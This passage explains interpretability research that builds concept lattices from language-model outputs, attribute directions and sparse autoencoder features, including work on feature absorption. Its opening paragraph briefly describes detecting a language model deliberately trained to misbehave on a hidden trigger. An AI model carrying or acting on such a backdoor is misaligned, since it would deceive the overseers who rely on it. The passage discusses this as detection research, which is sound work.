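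For some purposes, a direction can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it captures. An alarm, for example, only requires that the information be present. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that experimenters had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A single direction distinguished triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. It was computed from a handful of prompts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is doing something dangerous.

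### The same objection to mined rules

The same objection applies to mined rules, even those that predict the network's own answer, because an activation table cannot show what later layers use.

A rule among units alone has no labels to memorise, although with millions of candidates some will fit by chance. Once the table includes class labels, a long list of rules is more flexible than a linear probe, as the "exactly one" case shows. With negated units, the list can have a separate rule for every distinct row of crosses, so it can reproduce any labels as long as inputs with the same row have the same label. The rules for ImageNet classes with 236 alternatives each would therefore benefit from a control with random labels at least as much as a probe would.

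Researchers can also intervene on rules. Fischer and colleagues, for example, cut the weights from a rule's units to a class. But these interventions are less precise, because a rule is made up of whole units. Silencing the filter for animal torsos to test "sheep" would also affect horses and cows. In the first small table, silencing u1 and u2 would remove both their relative strength and their overall level, so we couldn't tell from a drop in accuracy which of the two the network had been using.

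## What do concept lattices show about language models?

Researchers have built concept lattices for language models from tables whose columns are attributes that people chose in advance, such as "can fly". They have also used tables whose columns are the features of a sparse autoencoder, which have no names until someone looks at the inputs that activate them. The first kind of lattice is easy to read but can only combine attributes that people supplied, while the second may contain groupings that nobody thought of.

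### Filling in the blanks

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, built lattices from BERT, a language model that learned by predicting hidden words. They wrote sentences with two blanks, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". To fill the column for "fly", they put that word in the second blank and read off the probability that BERT gave each animal for the first. They used three wordings per table and either averaged the probabilities or took the highest. Most of the probabilities are tiny, so they took logarithms, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and put a cross wherever

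(log p − smallest log p) / (largest log p − smallest log p) > α

A threshold α of about 0.6 worked best. In an example lattice Xiong and Staab drew, the eagle is at the meet of "fly" and "hunt", and the fish at the meet of "swim" and "hunt". BERT's units don't appear in the table, so the lattice describes BERT's answers, not its activations.

Xiong and Staab compared BERT's answers with three reference tables: 165 regions and their official languages, 354 animals and 25 behaviours, and 122 diseases and 33 symptoms. For languages, one version of the method ranked a right answer first 75 per cent of the time and in the top ten 97.5 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which compared BERT's last-layer activations for the two words, ranked a right answer first only 25 per cent of the time. For animals, BERT's answers to the fill-in-the-blank prompts had a right answer first 8 per cent of the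 time and in the top ten 49 per cent. To explain the gap between languages and animals, Xiong and Staab suggest that official languages come up more often in Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data. The scoring may also matter, because 40 per cent of the cells in the animal table have crosses, compared with under 3 per cent in the language table, and there may be many right answers when only one can rank first.

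They also tested whether the probabilities assigned each item to the right formal concepts. An item belongs to a formal concept if it has all the attributes in the concept's intent. They scored this with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when items are missing or wrong ones are included. The best scores were 0.71 for regions and 0.65 for animals. Ordinary BERT models scored close to zero on diseases, but BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical texts, reached 0.61.

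The language lattice contains a concept for regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium, although nobody had supplied that category. Xiong and Staab conclude that models like BERT implicitly carry out formal concept analysis, but their tests support only the weaker claim that BERT's probabilities reproduce many of the facts in the reference tables. They computed the lattice themselves, and they would have found the same concept using an atlas with the same list of official languages.

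### Attributes as directions

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, moved the construction inside the model. Each row is a thing, such as a German shepherd, represented by the last layer's activations averaged over its names ("German shepherd dog", "alsatian" and so on). Each column is an attribute, represented by a direction:

direction = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

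For "can fly", μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for things that can and can't fly. Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how activations vary within each group, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average positions along the direction. A thing gets a cross if its position is past the threshold, so each column is in effect a linear probe.

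The hypothesis is that such directions and thresholds give language models a lattice of concepts. Xiong proves that they always yield a complete lattice, but any table of crosses does, even one made from random directions. Researchers can test whether the crosses and their order match human categories.

For the test, Xiong took five domains from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. The two largest contain more than 7,000 animals and 7,000 plants. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o chose them and filled in the reference tables, and the tests therefore partly measure agreement between language models. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the directions reproduced the crosses in these tables with an F1 of 78 to 83 per cent for animals, plants and food, and 70 to 75 per cent for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45 to 50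 per cent.

To test the order, Xiong replaced the lattice's all-or-nothing rule with a graded score. One concept counts as a kind of another to the extent that it has the other's strong attributes. These scores matched WordNet's hierarchy with an F1 of 57 to 77 per cent. The lowest figure was for plants in Mistral-7B, where a baseline using plain averages scored higher, at 60.5 per cent.

Xiong also computed meets and joins, and on 200 pairs of concepts per domain this ranked the right answers higher than simpler methods did. The joins look sensible, and the top answers for a dog and a wolf include "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meets look less sensible, because the top answers for what is both a horse and a zebra are "horse", "pony" and "stallion", and no pony is a zebra. The scoring formula may be the cause. Xiong defines a meet as having the attributes of both concepts, as "monkey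 face" has both n1 and n2. But the score takes the smaller of the two values for each attribute, which keeps only the attributes the concepts share, and in a lattice those describe the join.

### What straight cuts can separate

Zhang and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features as columns and put a cross wherever a feature is active. To look up a human concept, they compute its closure, the smallest group of inputs that contains the concept and that the features can pick out. If the closure is the same as the concept, the features pick it out exactly. If the closure includes other inputs, no combination of the available features can include the whole concept and exclude those inputs. Two human concepts with the same closure can't be told apart by sets of features that are active on all their inputs.

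A better set of features might do what the available ones can't. The two conditions on convex regions from the previous section determine when suitable features could exist, and coloured dots on a sheet of paper can illustrate them. A ReLU feature is a straight line across the sheet, active for every dot on one side. If the red dots are in a corner, one line can separate them from the rest. If they are in the middle, surrounded by other colours, several lines can enclose them. But if the red dots form a horseshoe with a blue dot in the gap, no number of lines can separate them, because the area the lines enclose can't bend inwards around the blue dot.

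Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on dots like these. A single ReLU feature perfectly matched one cluster near the edge. For a surrounded cluster, the best single feature had an F1 of only 0.41, but seven features together reached 0.89. Combining features helped less on real text. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, three features raised the F1 from 0.54 to 0.59.

Straight cuts can also create a hierarchy where the data have none. In another experiment, twelve clusters overlapped, but none was a special case of another. The area assigned to an inner cluster by the features covered 92 to 95 per cent of its neighbour further out, while the area assigned to an outer cluster covered 70 to 73 per cent of its neighbour further in. This is probably because a cut has no far edge, so a feature that is active on an inner cluster tends to be active on clusters beyond it. In a lattice,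 the outer cluster could then look like a special case of the inner one.

### Looking for 26 letters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with an easy task. The inputs were all the tokens in the model's vocabulary made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and the human concepts were the 26 possible first letters. Each token followed two worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the researchers recorded the activations after layer 12. A linear probe on these activations identified the first letter 95.8 per cent of the time, so the activations contained this information. The 36 autoencoders covered every combination of three sizes, two types and six levels of sparsity.

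Exact closure was useless here because hardly any feature is active on every token that starts with a given letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore required a feature to be active on only 70 per cent of a concept's tokens. But features that each pass this rule can fail it when combined. Suppose a concept has five tokens and three features, one active on all five, one on the first four and one on the last four. Each feature passes, but only three tokens, or 60 per cent, activate all three. On the real data, combining all the features that passed excluded so many tokens that 84 per cent of letters in one type of autoencoder, and 99 per cent in the other, no longer fitted in their own group.

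They settled on a simpler rule, which takes the features that pass the 70 per cent test and makes the one active on the fewest tokens overall the concept's node in the lattice. This works better, but it gives up the combinations of features that formal concept analysis is designed to find. One feature also counts as included in another when 70 per cent of its tokens are, so A can be included in B, and B in C, without A being included in C. If seven of A's ten tokens are in B, and 70 of B's 100 tokens are in C, then A and C may have no tokens in common.

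Only 5 per cent of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs had a node in which at least 70 per cent of the tokens started with the letter. Choosing the feature with the best F1 instead also gave 5 per cent. In 55 per cent of the pairs, the node included nearly all the tokens for that letter and for no other, but was typically 2.7 times as large as it should have been. The node for "b", for instance, also contained "getBean" and "listBox".

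Depending on the letter, a letter's node contained 25 to 90 per cent of the tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3 to 27 per cent of those with it in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features represent something like "the letter near the start". No simple description fits well, though. A language model wrote a rule for the "b" node that scored 0.93 on a small test sample with fixed numbers of tokens inside and outside the node. The rule scored 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, which contains far more tokens that it can wrongly accept.

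### Human hierarchies and the model's own

Next, Zhang and colleagues tested whether narrower human concepts stayed inside broader ones. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", and every weekday belongs to the vocabulary of time. They tested 1,614 such pairs in each of 36 autoencoders, for a total of 58,104 cases. The table gives the main outcomes in per cent. For comparison, it includes random subsets of the broader concept that are the same size as the narrower one.

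| Narrower and broader concept | Nested | Same node | Neither inside the other | No usable node for the broader concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-letter beginning, first letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| random subset, first letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| word list, its group (weekdays, time) | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| random subset, its group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| all pairs, without random subsets | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

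Much of the 0.8 per cent figure comes from the rule of one node per concept, so it doesn't by itself show that the autoencoders scrambled the hierarchy. Most tokens that start with "tw" activate the feature for "t" and also the feature for "w", which is active on fewer tokens overall. The rule picks the smaller feature, so "tw" ends up under "w". A lattice can give "tw" two parents, as it does for "monkey face", but the rule allows only one node. When the broader concept had a usable node, that node still contained the narrower concept in 78 to 98 per cent of cases. The rule is not the whole explanation, though, because the random subsets ended up outside the broader concept's node far less often.

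For each feature, the researchers then found the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of the first feature's tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a short rule for each feature in a sample of these pairs, and applied the rules to new tokens in separate queries. A pair passed if the broader feature's rule matched the narrower feature's tokens and the narrower feature's rule did not match the broader feature's other tokens. The broader feature would then be a true hypernym of the narrower one, as "news media" is of "CNN".

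When the broader feature was active on under 1 per cent of tokens, 70 per cent of pairs passed. The share fell to 32 per cent when the broader feature was active on 1 to 10 per cent of tokens, and to 3 per cent when it was active on more than 10 per cent. No pair passed when the researchers swapped the broader feature for an unrelated one of the same size. The 70 per cent comes from only 40 pairs, so the true share could be from about 55 to 82 per cent. Most of the lattice is also unlike those 40 pairs, since 87 per cent of the narrower features were under a feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

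The hierarchy in the dots came from geometry, and the hierarchy here could too. Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder directions of the narrower and broader features were almost at right angles, so the directions alone don't explain why the narrower feature's tokens are a subset of the broader feature's. They attribute this nesting to how the tokens are distributed.

### What two features have in common

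A meet of two features contains the tokens that activate both. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For 31 per cent of the meets, Claude's rule had an F1 above 0.7 on new tokens. For tokens that activated one feature but not the other, only 1 to 4 per cent of the rules had an F1 above 0.7.

Some meets are predictable. One feature responds to names from the ancient world, such as "Hadrian" and "Pompeii", and another to words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Their meet contains words like "fossil" and "antiquity". Other meets are more surprising. A feature for forms of "add" and one for verbs of arranging and sorting share a group of verbs that mean "add", "insert" or "delete", and the rule for this group scored 0.94. A language model classified seven of the 37 well-described meets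 as new, meaning that the two features have nothing obvious in common.

These examples are the best evidence that combining features reveals groupings that neither feature shows alone. But the researchers had selected pairs that were often active together, so 31 per cent is probably too high for pairs in general. Being active together also doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. Claude found no pattern in six of the meets, even though some of those features were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. A language model's impression can't replace the test on new tokens either, because the model judged that a meet captured what the features shared about as often for badly described meets as for well-described ones.

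### Why a feature for S ignores "short"

As an autoencoder gets larger, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a small l. This does little harm, since both features are easy to recognise. The gaps mentioned earlier, such as a feature for S that is inactive on "short", are a bigger problem.

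The penalty on active features causes these gaps, because the penalty is lower when a single "short" feature also includes the information about the letter. Chanin and colleagues call this effect "feature absorption". In a small artificial example, an autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one of them could occur only together with another.

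Chanin and colleagues also showed that the absorbing feature affects the model's output. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which activates feature 1085 instead. Switching off feature 1085 harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature did. When they first removed the part of feature 1085 that points along a probe's direction for S, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They consider absorption a fault because someone who relied on a feature to detect bias or deception could miss cases without any warning.

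### Absorption as overlap

Chanin and colleagues' explanation of absorption involves a hierarchy, with a narrow concept inside a broad one. Zhang and colleagues looked for that hierarchy in the lattice and did not find it. None of the 7,067 absorbing features they counted across 31 autoencoders was below the letter feature it replaced.

One feature for S missed 682 test tokens, and another feature activated instead on 306 of them. This second feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of its tokens start with S. Zhang and colleagues therefore see two overlapping concepts, "s near the start" and "st anywhere". On tokens that belong to both, the autoencoder uses the more specific feature.

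The count of 7,067 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature is below the letter feature only if the letter feature is active on at least 70 per cent of its tokens, and an absorbing feature is active where the letter feature is not. Feature 1085 would probably fail this test too, even though every "short" starts with S. About half of the absorbing features' tokens do not start with the letter, which is stronger evidence and fits overlap better than hierarchy, at least for letters. Either way, the letter feature misses tokens that it should detect.

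The amount of absorption depends heavily on the number of features active on each token, which the researchers choose. The table shows how the features for a letter change in the largest top-k autoencoders, averaged over the 26 letters.

| Active features per token | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the letter's tokens that activate only a narrower feature | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the letter feature is active when a narrower one is | 41% | 91% | 99% |
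| Share of the letter feature's tokens that start with the letter | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Letters for which it is active on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

With 40 active features, the letter feature is fairly pure but has many gaps. With 160, most of the gaps close and the narrower features fit inside it. With 640, it responds to about nine letters and looks polysemantic. So the same layer can seem flat, hierarchical or muddled, depending on the autoencoder's training.

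### A fault or a missing word?

If polysemantic units come from superposition, each one is a mixture that a sparse autoencoder should separate. Zhang and colleagues instead count the inputs that activate any unit as a concept, so the unit that responds to cats and cars has a single concept in the lattice, though no ordinary word names it. They suggest that unnamed concepts like this are good candidates for new words, an idea they take from John Hewitt and others.

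Someone who sees a unit as a mixture will train a larger autoencoder and hope that the unit splits, while someone who sees it as an unnamed concept will look for a better description or combine it with other units to pick out something more specific. These approaches are compatible, since a larger autoencoder also provides more features to combine.

Calling every set of inputs a concept can't be wrong, but it explains very little, because even a unit that was active on randomly chosen inputs would have a concept. The claim becomes testable once someone proposes a description and tries it on new inputs, as people have done with the V shape. Claude proposed a rule for 79 per cent of a random sample of Gemma features, but only 26 per cent of the sample had a rule that passed the test on new tokens. The other features might be concepts that nobody has described yet, or mixtures with nothing to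 describe. Some may have a meaning that can't be seen from a list of isolated tokens, such as a role in a sentence.
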